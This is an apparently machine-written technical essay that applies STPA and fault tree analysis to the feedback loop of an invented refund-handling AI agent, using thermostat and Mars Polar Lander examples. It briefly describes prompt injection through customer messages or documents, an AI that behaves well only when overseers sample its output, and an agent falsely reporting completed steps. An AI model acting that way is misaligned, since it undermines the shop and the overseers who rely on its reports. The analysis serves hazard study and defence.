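# Applying STPA's feedback analysis to the tool outputs and documents an AI agent acts on

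## STPA, fault trees and the AI agent's loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which engineers use to identify how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for systems that depend heavily on software. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, in which one part gives commands and receives information about their effects. The analyst then asks how each command could become dangerous, and often finds that bad information is the cause.

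AI agents also depend on feedback. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, has software tools carry it out, and reads the results before choosing the next. Many tools only fetch information, such as a customer record, a web page or a paragraph from a policy manual. If that information is false, the agent may take a wrong action that seems justified. Fault tree analysis, an older method than STPA, can show which combinations of such faults are enough to cause harm. Nuclear engineers have combined the two methods by giving bad information its own event in the tree, called an "unsafe information flow".

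### Accidents with no broken part

Much traditional hazard analysis models an accident as a chain of failures. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a tank in their STPA handbook. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal gives way under operating pressure, and the fragments injure people or damage equipment. Breaking any link prevents the accident, so the engineer keeps the moisture out, uses thicker metal or puts a barrier around the tank.

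That works for tanks but much less well for the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft NASA lost in 1999. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors on the legs. Unfolding the legs also produced a false signal from those sensors. Engineers expected that noise, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, and the software began reading the sensors early because its developers wanted to spread the processor's workload. It registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed, and there is no good answer, because the sensors behaved as sensors of that kind do and the software did what its requirements called for.

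In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) uses cases like this to build a different accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Every system has limits it must stay within, such as the force with which the lander could hit the ground. An accident happens when the controls on the system do not enforce such a limit. This can happen because a part breaks, a requirement is missing, two parts interact badly, or a signal is false.

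False signals are important in Leveson's account. Operators who stood next to their machines could hear and feel what the machines were doing. With remote control they no longer could, so designers had to decide in advance what operators would need to know. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, the control panel showed only that power had reached a valve, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had moved.

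### The four steps, on a thermostat

A household thermostat has every part of the control loop that STPA needs. The thermostat is the *controller*, which decides and gives commands. Its *control actions* are the commands "heater on" and "heater off". The room is the controlled process, and the thermometer's reading is the *feedback*, information about the room that returns to the controller. Feedback updates the *process model*, which Leveson and Thomas describe as the controller's internal beliefs about what it controls. A thermostat's model contains only the current temperature, the target temperature, and a rule that heating makes the room warmer, while an air traffic controller's contains far more. Both choose commands based on their models, so a sensible rule can give a dangerous command when the model is wrong.

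The analysis has four steps.

1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst lists the *losses*, the outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, and then the *hazards*, the states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. With a heater in a nursery, the loss is harm to a child and the hazard is a room above a safe temperature.
2. **Model the control structure.** The analyst draws who commands what, and what information comes back.
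3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** These are commands, given or withheld, that lead to a hazard in a particular context. "The thermostat keeps the heater on when the room is already above the safe temperature" is one. Timing counts as well, since a command can come too early or too late, or last too long.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** For each unsafe control action the analyst works backwards to what could cause it.

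Suppose the thermometer hangs in the draught of an open window. It reads 15 degrees while the cot, on the other side of the room, is at 30. The thermometer is measuring the air around it correctly and the thermostat is following its rule, so the heater stays on. Nothing is broken in this loss scenario, and replacing the thermometer with a better one would not help.

Leveson and Thomas insist that STPA considers worst cases, without debating how likely they are. A hazard need not always end in a loss (someone may walk in and open the door), and an unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard already exists.

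### Fault trees

Unlike STPA, fault tree analysis is often used mainly to estimate how likely an unwanted event is. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised it in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, and the nuclear industry adopted it widely after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top of the tree and works down through its causes to *basic events*, which need no further breakdown. Logic gates join the levels. An OR gate means that any one of the inputs is enough to produce the event above it, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen.

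Give the nursery heater a cut-out, a separate switch that kills the power when the room gets too hot. The tree then looks like this:

- **Top event:** the heater overheats the room.
- **AND gate:** the heater stays on too long, *and* the cut-out does not trip.
- **OR gate, below "the heater stays on too long":** the thermometer reads too low, *or* the heater's relay sticks in the "on" position.

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, gives the *minimal cut sets* as the main result that a fault tree yields without any numbers. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were left out. The heater has two: a low reading together with a dead cut-out, and a stuck relay together with a dead cut-out. Each set contains two events, so no single fault overheats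 the room.

Numbers can come afterwards. Say that in a given year the thermometer reads too low with probability 0.01, the relay sticks with probability 0.02 and the cut-out is dead with probability 0.001 (all three figures are invented), and that the three faults are independent of one another. The usual procedure multiplies within each cut set and adds up the results:

(0.01 × 0.001) + (0.02 × 0.001) = 0.00003

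That is three chances in 100,000. Suppose the builder saved money by wiring the cut-out to the thermostat's thermometer. If that thermometer reads too low, the heater stays on and the cut-out doesn't trip, so this one fault is a minimal cut set by itself. The total rises to about 0.01, more than 300 times the earlier figure. Engineers call this a *common cause failure*, in which one cause disables several components meant to back each other up. The second design has as many safety devices as the first, but it is far more likely to fail because the thermostat and the cut-out rely on the same reading.

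### Where the two methods part

*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) says that STPA concentrates on unsafe interactions between components, while fault tree analysis concentrates on component failures. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes the two as similar, but says STPA covers a broader set of scenarios because it includes those in which nothing fails. Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim. They write in their handbook that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson invented STPA, and the handbook cites workshop presentations as support, so the claim is best treated as the view of STPA's advocates.

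The distinction between the two methods is also less sharp than it sounds. Stamatelatos and colleagues allow human errors, software errors and any other pertinent event into a fault tree. An analyst could write "thermometer hangs in a draught" into a box and the gates would handle it, but the analyst has to think of the draught first. According to the NASA handbook, a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, not every possible cause. STPA's procedure has the analyst search the feedback path for this kind of problem, which doesn't guarantee finding it but gives the analyst more guidance than an empty box in a fault tree.

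The disagreement about probabilities is sharper. Giving an event a probability assumes that it happens with some stable randomness, as metal fatigue roughly does. Leveson and Thomas hold that software and people don't satisfy that assumption. If they are right, a fault tree that includes software can still be logically sound, but its probabilities mean little. The NASA authors leave room for this, since they call the tree a qualitative model that can be, and often is, evaluated with numbers. So it is fairly natural to use STPA to find unsafe behaviour and the reasons for it, and a fault tree to see which of those reasons suffice alone, which must combine with others, and, where decent data exist, how often to expect them.

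### The agent's loop

A language model by itself only produces text. According to Anthropic's guide *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, other code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model combines the standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's request into one input, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

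Codex appends new material to its prompt, whereas a thermostat's new reading replaces its old one. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, largely because this lets the provider reuse earlier computation and save money. If the user's working folder changes partway through, Codex adds a message about the new folder and keeps the message about the old one. All of this material is the model's *context*, and the next decision depends on all of it. A false result from the second step is still in the context at the twentieth, perhaps beside a later result that contradicts it, and nothing in the loop itself marks which one to trust.

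According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building toolkit, instructions, tool definitions, requests and results accumulate in the context until it nears its size limit. The software then replaces the older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the session. After that, the agent works from a summary of what its tools returned, so a mistake can persist after the record that would have exposed it is gone.

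Leveson and Thomas list the absence of feedback loops among the assumptions that traditional, part-by-part analysis depends on. An AI agent is mostly a feedback loop. Fault trees can handle loops to a limited extent, and the NASA handbook explains how to cut them so that the tree's logic isn't circular. STPA, by contrast, starts from the loops.

### A refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. The agent has five tools. `read_ticket` returns the customer's message. `search_policy` retrieves passages from the shop's policy documents. `get_order` returns an order's amount, its delivery status and whether the shop has already refunded it. `issue_refund` pays the refund, and `send_email` emails the customer. An *observation* is anything a tool or retrieval step puts into the agent's context.

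The shop wants to avoid three losses, and a hazard leads to each of them.

| Hazard | Loss it leads to |
|---|---|
| H-1: the shop pays a refund that it does not owe | L-1: the shop loses money |
| H-2: order details go to someone other than the customer | L-2: a customer's data reach a stranger |
| H-3: the shop does not pay a refund that it owes | L-3: a customer ends up out of pocket |

The hazards mention neither the model nor any tool. This follows the rule in Leveson and Thomas's handbook that a hazard describes the state of the whole system, because naming a component narrows the search for causes before it begins. A hazard must also be something the designer can control. The shop can control whether a customer's address goes out, but not what a stranger does with it.

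In an ordinary case, a customer writes that a 40-euro parcel never came. The agent reads the message, finds the policy that allows refunds for lost parcels, and looks up the order. The record shows that the courier marked the parcel as lost and that there was no earlier refund. The agent pays the 40 euros and emails the customer to confirm.

Suppose a member of staff refunded the same order by hand an hour ago, and the record that `get_order` reads does not yet show the refund. The agent goes through the same steps for the same reasons, and the shop pays twice, which is H-1. The model reasoned properly from what it had, the policy was right, the payment went through as it should, and the order tool returned what was in its database. This is the same kind of failure as the draughty thermometer, and an engineer who has never seen a language model would recognise it.

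The other tools are less familiar. A thermometer measures only temperature, and its reading can be too high, too low, late or missing. A customer's message or a policy document is free text, so it can be wrong about anything, or only half right. It can also contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction, which somebody may have put there on purpose. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) offers some evidence that STPA can identify this kind of problem. It applied STPA to a hazard-analysis tool with a language model among its controllers, and one of the hazards it found was a tampered system description that steered the model's analysis. But the builders were examining their own tool, and finding one such hazard does not show how many others they missed.

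The main question for the refund agent is whether one bad observation can cause H-1, H-2 or H-3 when everything else is working. In fault tree terms, that observation would be a minimal cut set with a single member. If it can, the next question is whether engineers can find it with methods built for thermometers and valve indicators when the reading is a page of prose.

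## Drawing the agent's control structure

An analyst needs to know every route by which observations reach the agent before working out whether one bad observation can cause a hazard. The analyst records those routes in STPA's second step, by drawing the control structure. The refund agent's diagram is not much bigger than a thermostat's, which has two boxes and two arrows, but its arrows are harder to label because a customer can report a fact and ask for money in the same sentence.

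### Three kinds of arrow

Leveson and Thomas allow three kinds of arrow. Control actions point down from a controller to whatever it controls, and feedback points up. Anything else, such as updates between two controllers at the same level, is *other information* and runs sideways. A box's height therefore shows its authority relative to the others. A box in the middle can be both controller and controlled, as aircraft automation is when it takes commands from the pilots and sends commands to the brakes.

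The arrows show what information passes, not how it is transmitted. Leveson and Thomas would label an arrow "wheel speed" rather than "encoded digital packets". For the refund agent, a useful label is "whether the order has been refunded", not "tool output".

It is tempting to call anything that makes something happen a control action. But a high temperature reading can make a controller switch on a fan, and the reading is still feedback. The handbook offers three better tests:

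- **Purpose.** A controller makes decisions in order to reach a goal. A thermometer can report a temperature without having one.
- **Supervision.** A controller typically monitors what is below it, is better placed to judge how things are going, and steps in when necessary.
- **Authority.** Air traffic control gives pilots instructions that they generally have to follow, and pilots cannot give orders to air traffic control.

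Air traffic control has to respond when a pilot declares an emergency, but by these tests the declaration is still feedback. Authority also doesn't depend on obedience. A pilot may ignore an instruction if safety requires it, but the control arrow still runs from air traffic control to the pilot.

Mislabelling an arrow usually does little damage, according to Leveson and Thomas. If an analyst labels a control action as feedback, they will not consider what happens when it is missing or late during the third step of STPA. But they will consider this for all feedback in the fourth step, and will find the same scenarios there.

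### The agent in the middle

At a workshop in March 2026, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, set an exercise on how engineers at Google handle software outages. Participants read the primer for on-call engineers and looked for a controlled process, a controller, control actions and feedback. For the refund agent, the equivalent reading is its standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools. The result looks like this:

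```
                        SHOP STAFF ----------------------+
                         |      ^                        |
  refund rules and       |      |  log of the            |  refunds
  instructions           v      |  agent's cases         |  by hand
 CUSTOMER -----------> REFUND AGENT                      |
            message      |      ^                        |
  refunds and emails     |      |  order record          |
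                         v      |  and receipts          |
                ORDERS, PAYMENTS AND EMAIL <-------------+
```

Staff write the refund rules, so the rules enter the diagram from above the agent. Leveson and Thomas count standing procedures, such as those an airline gives its crews, as a form of control. The customer is drawn to one side because neither the customer nor the agent has authority over the other.

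The long arrow on the right matters most for the double refund described earlier. Staff and the agent can both refund the same order, and only the order record connects them. Leveson and Thomas warn that several controllers can send conflicting commands to one process with no way to notice the conflict. An engineer who drew the diagram before launch could have spotted the problem.

The analyst then checks whether the agent gets the information it needs. The handbook works from each responsibility to the belief it depends on, and from the belief to a source. An aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must know that the aircraft is skidding, so it needs the wheel speeds. The same exercise for the refund agent gives:

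| Responsibility | What the agent must believe correctly | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Refund an order only once [H-1] | Whether anyone has already refunded it | `get_order` |
| Refund only what the rules allow [H-1] | What the rules are, and what happened to the parcel | `search_policy`, `get_order`, `read_ticket` |
| Send order details only to the customer [H-2] | Which address is the customer's | `read_ticket` |
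| Pay the refunds that are owed [H-3] | Whether the claim is valid, and whether the payment went through | All of the above, and the receipt from `issue_refund` |

The third row has a gap because `get_order` returns no email address. The agent can get an address only from the customer's message, so if a stranger asks about someone else's order, the only address the agent has for the reply is the one the stranger gave. This can cause H-2 even when every tool works correctly. The shop could close the gap by having `get_order` return the address on file.

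### Where earlier analyses put the AI

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) puts the AI at the bottom of the diagram, inside the controlled process, with people as its controllers. AI controllers and systems of several interacting agents are out of scope. In the paper's worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bombing plans. People act as the sensor by sampling flagged and unflagged chats, and as the actuator by updating the agent.

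Barrett and colleagues' prompts for the feedback path concern what people learn about the AI, although they would suit almost any system. The analyst asks whether the sensor works, whether its information is wrong, missing or late, and whether network delays or limited bandwidth could be the reason. In one scenario, the agent predicts which chats its overseers will sample and behaves well only in those. Barrett and colleagues also include a case where false information reaches the agent and leads it to decide that a certain group is harmless, but they classify this as a problem inside the controlled process. In the refund agent's diagram, it would be on an arrow into the agent, where an analyst would look for it.

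Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, drew a control structure much closer to the refund agent's. It shows a coding agent inside an AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. A software engineer and a safety and security function can both command the agent, and the company's code is below it in the structure. The agent performs two of the seven control actions they analyse: writing code and running shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system.

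With a language model's help, Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into some 30 types. Nine types concern feedback, and five of those can lead to an unsafe action by the agent. The five include stale feedback and information that was accurate in its original context but does not apply to the present one. They do not include false or fabricated feedback, which the researchers trace only to unsafe actions by the engineer and the safety function. That omission is odd, because the agent reads files other people wrote. The researchers describe the types as candidates and not a complete list, so the omission is weak evidence of how easily coding agents are fooled. It does suggest that analysts can draw a feedback arrow into the agent without asking what false feedback could do there.

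*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) recommends studying the interface between an agent and its surroundings, as safety engineers do with human operators, but it doesn't draw a control structure. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) doesn't draw one either, and goes straight from losses to harmful behaviour for a calendar agent. Skipping the diagram is quicker and may be enough for an agent with three tools, but the analyst then has to remember every route into the agent unaided.

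### The five tools, call by call

Each tool call has two halves, the request that goes out and the result that comes back, and they often need different labels.

| Tool | The call | The result |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Other information: a request to read | Other information: the customer's account of events and what they want |
| `search_policy` | Other information: a search query. Also a control action if the query leaves the shop | Control action from staff to the agent: the refund rules |
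| `get_order` | Other information: a request to read | Feedback: amount, delivery status, earlier refunds |
| `issue_refund` | Control action: pay the customer | Feedback: the payment system accepted the request |
| `send_email` | Control action: release information to an address | Feedback: the mail system accepted the message |

Each label describes what its route is for, so if `search_policy` returns last year's rules, the arrow keeps its label and the outdated passage is a fault on that route. The last two results also need careful reading, because a payment system can accept a request without the money ever arriving. The valve signal at Three Mile Island similarly showed only that the valve had been commanded to close.

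A thermostat receives the temperature without requesting it, but the agent sees the order record only if the model calls `get_order`. The causes of missing feedback therefore include the model not making that call.

Some of these labels are debatable. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly draw different structures from the same sources, and they value the method because it lets others audit such judgements. Four of the judgements for the refund agent need justifying.

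Suppose an outside company runs the policy search, and the agent types in "lost parcel refund" followed by the customer's name, address and order number. Sending the query causes H-2, because order details reach someone other than the customer before any result comes back. A "read-only" label would not help. Doshi and colleagues want tool providers to supply labels of that kind, but they propose a separate one for whether data are sensitive. The query needs an entry as a control action because sending it can cause a hazard by itself. The handbook's reassurance about mislabelled arrows does not hold here. An analyst who files the query under information will ask whether it is missing or late, but the harm comes from a query that arrived on time with too much in it. If the search runs on the shop's own servers, the extra entry is unnecessary.

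The customer's message is other information, because the customer wants a refund but does not supervise the agent and has no authority over it. The message can still trigger a refund, as a pilot's emergency call can trigger a response. It helps to separate the claim ("my parcel never came"), which the agent should check against the order record, from the request ("please refund me"), which the agent should judge against the rules. The model may obey the message anyway, because the shop's rules and the customer's message both end up as text in one context, whereas the pilot's pedal and the wheel sensor in an aircraft are separate devices. The diagram doesn't show this shared context because it leaves out the physical medium, so the analyst should note it beside the diagram.

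Bellay and colleagues suggest handing data-heavy subtasks to specialised agents that report back to a coordinating agent. Suppose the shop adds a second agent that reads long policy documents and sends the refund agent a one-paragraph summary. Assigning this work is a control action, and the summary is feedback. But the refund agent cannot really supervise the second agent, because it never sees the documents and has nothing to check the summary against. If the second agent can only read and condense, the analyst can treat it as part of the route by which the rules reach the refund agent, which engineers call an "intermediate processor". If it can also pay refunds or send emails, it is a controller and needs its own control actions in the diagram.

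**The software around the model.** The model only requests a refund, and other software pays it. In the agents that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes, the application is responsible for carrying out or refusing the calls the model requests. *Agentao* (2026), which presents software for running such agents, likewise separates the model's proposal from the decision on whether and how to execute it. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) shows this layer as a separate box, a tool server, in its diagram of an agent that directs surveillance drones.

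For the refund agent, the answer depends on whether the software can refuse a request. If it carries out every request, it is only an actuator and can stay inside the agent's box. If it can block a second refund on the same order, it has authority over what the agent does and needs a box with its own feedback. The analyst then has to ask where that feedback comes from. If the software checks for earlier refunds in the record that `get_order` reads, both the agent and the software will miss a refund that is entered late, as with the shared thermometer in the nursery.

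### What is inside one sensor

So far `search_policy` has been a single arrow. Suppose the shop's rule is that it refunds lost parcels in full, unless the customer asked the courier to leave the parcel outside. Between that sentence and the agent's decision there may be six parts, and each of them can lose the exception:

1. **The source record** is the policy document. It may be an old version, from before the shop added the exception.
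2. **The API**, the interface through which one program queries another, may serve a stored copy that is out of date.
3. **The retriever** picks passages that resemble the query. It may miss the exception if that appears under "delivery preferences".
4. **The ranker** sorts the passages and keeps the best few. The exception may come sixth when the agent gets five.
5. **The summariser** shortens what is left, and may drop everything after "unless".
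6. **The context window** limits how much text the model can take in at once. By the time the agent decides, a summary without the exception may have replaced the passage.

In all six cases, the agent sees a clear rule with no exception. The repairs are entirely different, which is why the diagram needs to show what is inside the box. `Agentao` formats and sanitises tool output after execution, which adds another place where the output could change.

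Leveson and Thomas leave such parts out of the first drawing and add them when they start looking for causes. A command to a remotely piloted aircraft may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a transmitter, a satellite and a receiver, but their first diagram would show one arrow. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, also treat sensors as optional and note that many published examples have none. They ask for enough detail to reason about safety and add more as the analysis requires.

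When drawing an agent's tools, the analyst can reasonably leave out parts that cannot change the content of an observation by themselves. A network cable either delivers the passage or doesn't, so the "no answer" case covers its failure. The ranker needs a box because it can change what the agent reads, but its inner workings don't, because the analyst can check its output without them. A part that two routes share should also get a box, even if it seems unimportant, since its failure affects both. For `get_order`, the payment system and the order database should have separate boxes, because a manual refund may appear in the payment system an hour before it reaches the order database.

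### Where the agent keeps its beliefs

A thermostat's process model includes a stored temperature that an engineer can look up. For software that reconfigures itself while running, Diemert and Weber treat the shared store of knowledge as the process model. But the refund agent's underlying model has no variable called "already refunded". Walsh and colleagues describe the general change as a shift from explicit logic to statistical models learned from data.

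Barrett and colleagues define an AI controller's process model as the AI's understanding of the controlled process from its training, but they do not analyse such a model. Their definition covers what "lost in transit" means and how refunds usually work, but not whether somebody refunded a particular order this morning, which the agent can learn only from its context. The definition is too narrow for a tool-using agent, whose process model has to include both the context and the *weights*, the numbers inside the model that training sets.

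An agent can receive correct feedback and still hold a wrong belief. In an example from Bellay and colleagues, a model asked which team a basketball player is on may name a former team even though newer information is available to it. The refund agent could make the same mistake with a policy. Suppose most shops in its training data accept returns for 30 days, but this shop accepts them for 14. The agent may still apply the 30-day limit after `search_policy` returns the right passage.

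The context is evidence of what the agent believes, but it is not conclusive. Asking the agent is not reliable either. Bellay and colleagues warn that an agent may carry out only the first and last of five steps and report that it completed all five.

The analyst can write down the beliefs that a safe action requires, as in the table of responsibilities, in plain statements such as "nobody has refunded this order", "the current rules allow this refund" and "this address belongs to the customer". After a bad refund, the analyst can check the log to see whether the context contained the right information when the agent acted. If it did not, the fault lies somewhere on the information's route to the agent. If it did, the shop can rerun the case with that one fact changed and see whether the agent's decision changes too. If the agent pays whether the record reads "refunded" or "not refunded",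 better feedback will not fix the problem.

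## Tracing an unsafe action back to the feedback behind it

The control structure shows what information reaches the refund agent, but not which information matters for safety. A record can be out of date for years without causing harm if no dangerous command depends on it. STPA's third step therefore identifies unsafe commands, and its fourth traces each one back to its causes, many of which involve the information the agent receives or how it reaches the agent.

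### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas give four types of unsafe control action (UCA):

1. The controller does not give a command, and a hazard follows.
2. The controller gives a command, and a hazard follows.
3. The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

They call this list provably complete and treat anything else as a subcategory of one of the four. The list covers the forms a bad command can take, but an analyst may still miss situations in which paying a refund is a bad idea.

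The fourth type applies only to commands with a duration, such as holding down a brake. A refund has no duration, so the analyst can write "not applicable". The third type does apply. Suppose the refund agent emails "your refund is on its way" before it pays, and the payment then fails. The customer stops asking, and the shop never pays a refund it owes (H-3).

A properly written UCA has five parts:

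| Part | In UCA-1 |
|---|---|
| Source | The refund agent |
| Type | issues |
| Control action | a refund |
| Context | when the shop has already refunded the order |
| Link to a hazard | [H-1] |

"Context" here means the circumstances of the command, not the text that a language model has in front of it. The refund agent has four UCAs:

- **UCA-1:** The agent issues a refund when the shop has already refunded the order [H-1].
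- **UCA-2:** The agent issues a refund when the order is not eligible [H-1].
- **UCA-3:** The agent sends order details to an address that is not the customer's [H-2].
- **UCA-4:** The agent does not issue a refund when the shop owes one [H-3].

Four UCAs are enough to show the method, but a real analysis would have more. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to check any command that includes a quantity for values that are too large or too small, and `issue_refund` includes an amount. Refunding 400 euros on a 40-euro order leads to H-1, and refunding 4 euros leads to H-3.

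Every UCA needs a context because, as Leveson and Thomas point out, engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. Beginners sometimes write the consequence instead of the context. For example, "The agent issues a refund, resulting in a loss" is true of some refunds, but a designer can't tell from it when the agent should withhold one.

### Why the context leaves out what the agent believes

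A UCA should state the actual context of a command, not the controller's belief about that context. Leveson and Thomas would count it as a mistake to write UCA-1 as "the agent issues a refund when it wrongly believes that nobody has refunded the order". In their example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller brakes during take-off. The correct UCA gives the context as "during normal takeoff", and the incorrect one says that the controller believes the aircraft is landing. A false belief is one possible cause of the command, and STPA identifies causes in its fourth step.

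The wording of an unsafe control action (UCA) determines which of the refund agent's double refunds the analyst will examine. The agent might refund an order twice in three different cases. In the first, the order record doesn't show the earlier refund. In the second, the record shows it, but the customer writes that the money never arrived. In the third, the agent reads that the shop has already refunded the order but pays anyway, because its instructions say to refund every lost parcel and mention no exception. The agent has a false belief about the earlier refund only in the first case. A UCA written around that belief would exclude the other two before the analyst started looking for causes, although the shop loses the same 40 euros each time.

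The true condition is also easier to check than what a language model believed at the time, because the shop's payment records show whether it refunded an order twice.

### How a belief goes wrong

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command. The controller may break down, its rule for making decisions may be flawed, another controller may give it an unsafe command, or its process model may not match reality. They then break down the mismatch with reality into four causes:

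| Cause of the flawed process model | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The feedback is wrong | `get_order` reports no earlier refund, but there was one |
| The feedback is correct, but the controller misreads or ignores it | The record shows a refund, and the agent takes it to be for the customer's other order |
| The feedback comes late or never | `get_order` gets no answer from the database, and the agent carries on as if there had been no refund |
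| The feedback does not exist | Staff can refund in store credit, and `get_order` has no field for it |

In the third row's example, an answer is missing and the controller fills the gap with a default. Leveson and Thomas warn about this combination in particular, because missing feedback would do less harm if the controller treated it as missing.

Their example of misread feedback again involves aircraft brakes. While the anti-skid system is working, a wheel can stop turning for a moment, and its sensor correctly reports a speed of zero. The brake controller then treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

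After identifying the faulty belief and the feedback behind it, the analyst has to find out what went wrong with the feedback. Leveson and Thomas distinguish information that never arrives from information that arrives but is inadequate.

Information may never arrive because:

- the sensor sent it, but the controller did not receive it;
- the condition reached the sensor, but the sensor sent nothing;
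- the condition never reached the sensor;
- the design has no such sensor or feedback.

Information may arrive but be inadequate because:

- the sensor responded properly, but something changed the information on the way;
- the sensor responded badly;
- nobody designed the sensor to provide what the controller needs.

A sensor of that last kind can be entirely accurate. When a wheel locks and the aircraft slides, a wheel speed of zero is correct and says nothing about the aircraft's speed. An order record has the same weakness if "delivered" means that the courier scanned the parcel at a door, which might have been a neighbour's. (Leveson and Thomas add one question for security, whether an adversary could have interfered with the feedback.)

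The STPA Handbook shows how easy it is to stop tracing causes too early by leaving one of its own scenarios unfinished. An aircraft lands and the controller does not brake, because no touchdown signal arrived and it believes the aircraft is still in the air. The handbook then prints a reminder, "Why? This scenario needs to be finished." and lists several possible reasons: the wheels may skim over water on a wet runway and turn too slowly, a filter may delay the wheel-speed signal, a crosswind landing may give conflicting signals, or a sensor may fail. An engineer could act on any of these reasons, but could do little knowing only that no touchdown signal arrived.

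### Thomas's four classes of scenario

These lists are useful prompts, but they do not tell an analyst where to start or when the search is finished. John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, quotes a complaint that the UCA step works well and the scenario step feels "ad-hoc". In response, Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gave scenarios a fixed form too. There are four classes, according to where in the control loop things go wrong. For a command that the controller should not have given, the templates are:

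| Class | Template |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller gives the command in the unsafe context. An input to the controller correctly indicates that context. |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | The feedback or other input does not adequately indicate the context. The context is true. |
| 3. Unsafe control path | The controller does not give the command in that context. The controlled process receives it anyway. |
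| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The controlled process does not receive the command. It behaves as if it had. |

The wording of each class depends on the type of UCA. In UCA-4, the agent fails to pay a refund. Class 1 then means that the agent's input correctly shows that the shop owes the refund, but the agent does not issue it. Class 2 means that the shop owes the refund, but the input does not show this.

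The analyst fills in the template from the unsafe control action (UCA), which takes little thought, and then asks why the UCA could happen. Thomas wants at least two kinds of answer, one in which something fails and one in which nothing fails. The analyst often has to get these answers from people who know the system. Thomas reports that this took less than 15 minutes in one real project.

For class 1, Thomas suggests looking at six things that could explain the command:

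- the controller's responsibilities;
- its decision rule;
- its beliefs;
- how it interprets what it receives;
- what mode it is in;
- its other inputs.

The list includes other inputs because class 1 assumes only that one particular input is correct. Another input may contradict it or report an emergency that seems to override it.

An analyst who traces those other inputs could end up following them across the whole diagram, so Thomas stops the class 1 analysis at the controller's boundary. The analyst records which inputs would lead to the command and leaves their sources to class 2.

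For class 2, Thomas lists common causes. The feedback may be missing from the design, or the sensor may not provide it. It may be incorrect, incomplete, corrupted, early or late, or it may conflict with other feedback. The controller may also receive too much feedback, or receive it in a form it cannot use. In a shorter tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) matches flaws in feedback with flaws in belief. Late feedback, for example, corresponds to a belief that the controller updates too late. If no feedback arrives, the controller may keep whatever it believed at the start. The refund agent may well start by believing that nobody has refunded the order, because that is true of most orders.

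Thomas accepts that his procedure has more rules than the old one and takes longer to teach, but he leaves open whether it takes longer to carry out. Describing how the procedure works does not show whether it also finds more scenarios.

### The Mars Polar Lander, in two classes

Thomas demonstrates the procedure on the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed because its software cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground. According to *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a report by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. In tests, unfolding the legs usually triggered a false signal that lasted long enough to count as one. The software stored that signal and acted on it at 40 metres. The lander would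 have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the intended 2.4.

The UCA is that the engine controller shuts down the engines when the lander is in the air. Filled in for this UCA, the class 2 template reads:

- The touchdown feedback does not indicate that the lander is in the air.
- The lander is in the air.

The analyst now assumes that nothing has failed. For a sensor, Thomas takes this to mean that it gave the output its specification calls for with that input. The output was "touchdown", which in his simplified version the specification calls for whenever vibration exceeds some threshold. So the analyst can ask what could cause that much vibration while the lander is in the air. A mechanical engineer who has never heard of STPA could answer that the legs shake when they unfold, or that the parachute jolts the lander when it opens.

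Thomas's candidate remedies include a radar altimeter as a second source, a rule to ignore touchdown signals before a certain time, and a filter that discards short signals. A filter delays engine shutdown, and JPL explains that the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and required two positive readings, which was already a filter, but most of the false signals outlasted it. A longer filter would have used up more of the 50 milliseconds.

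The class 1 template sounds less plausible:

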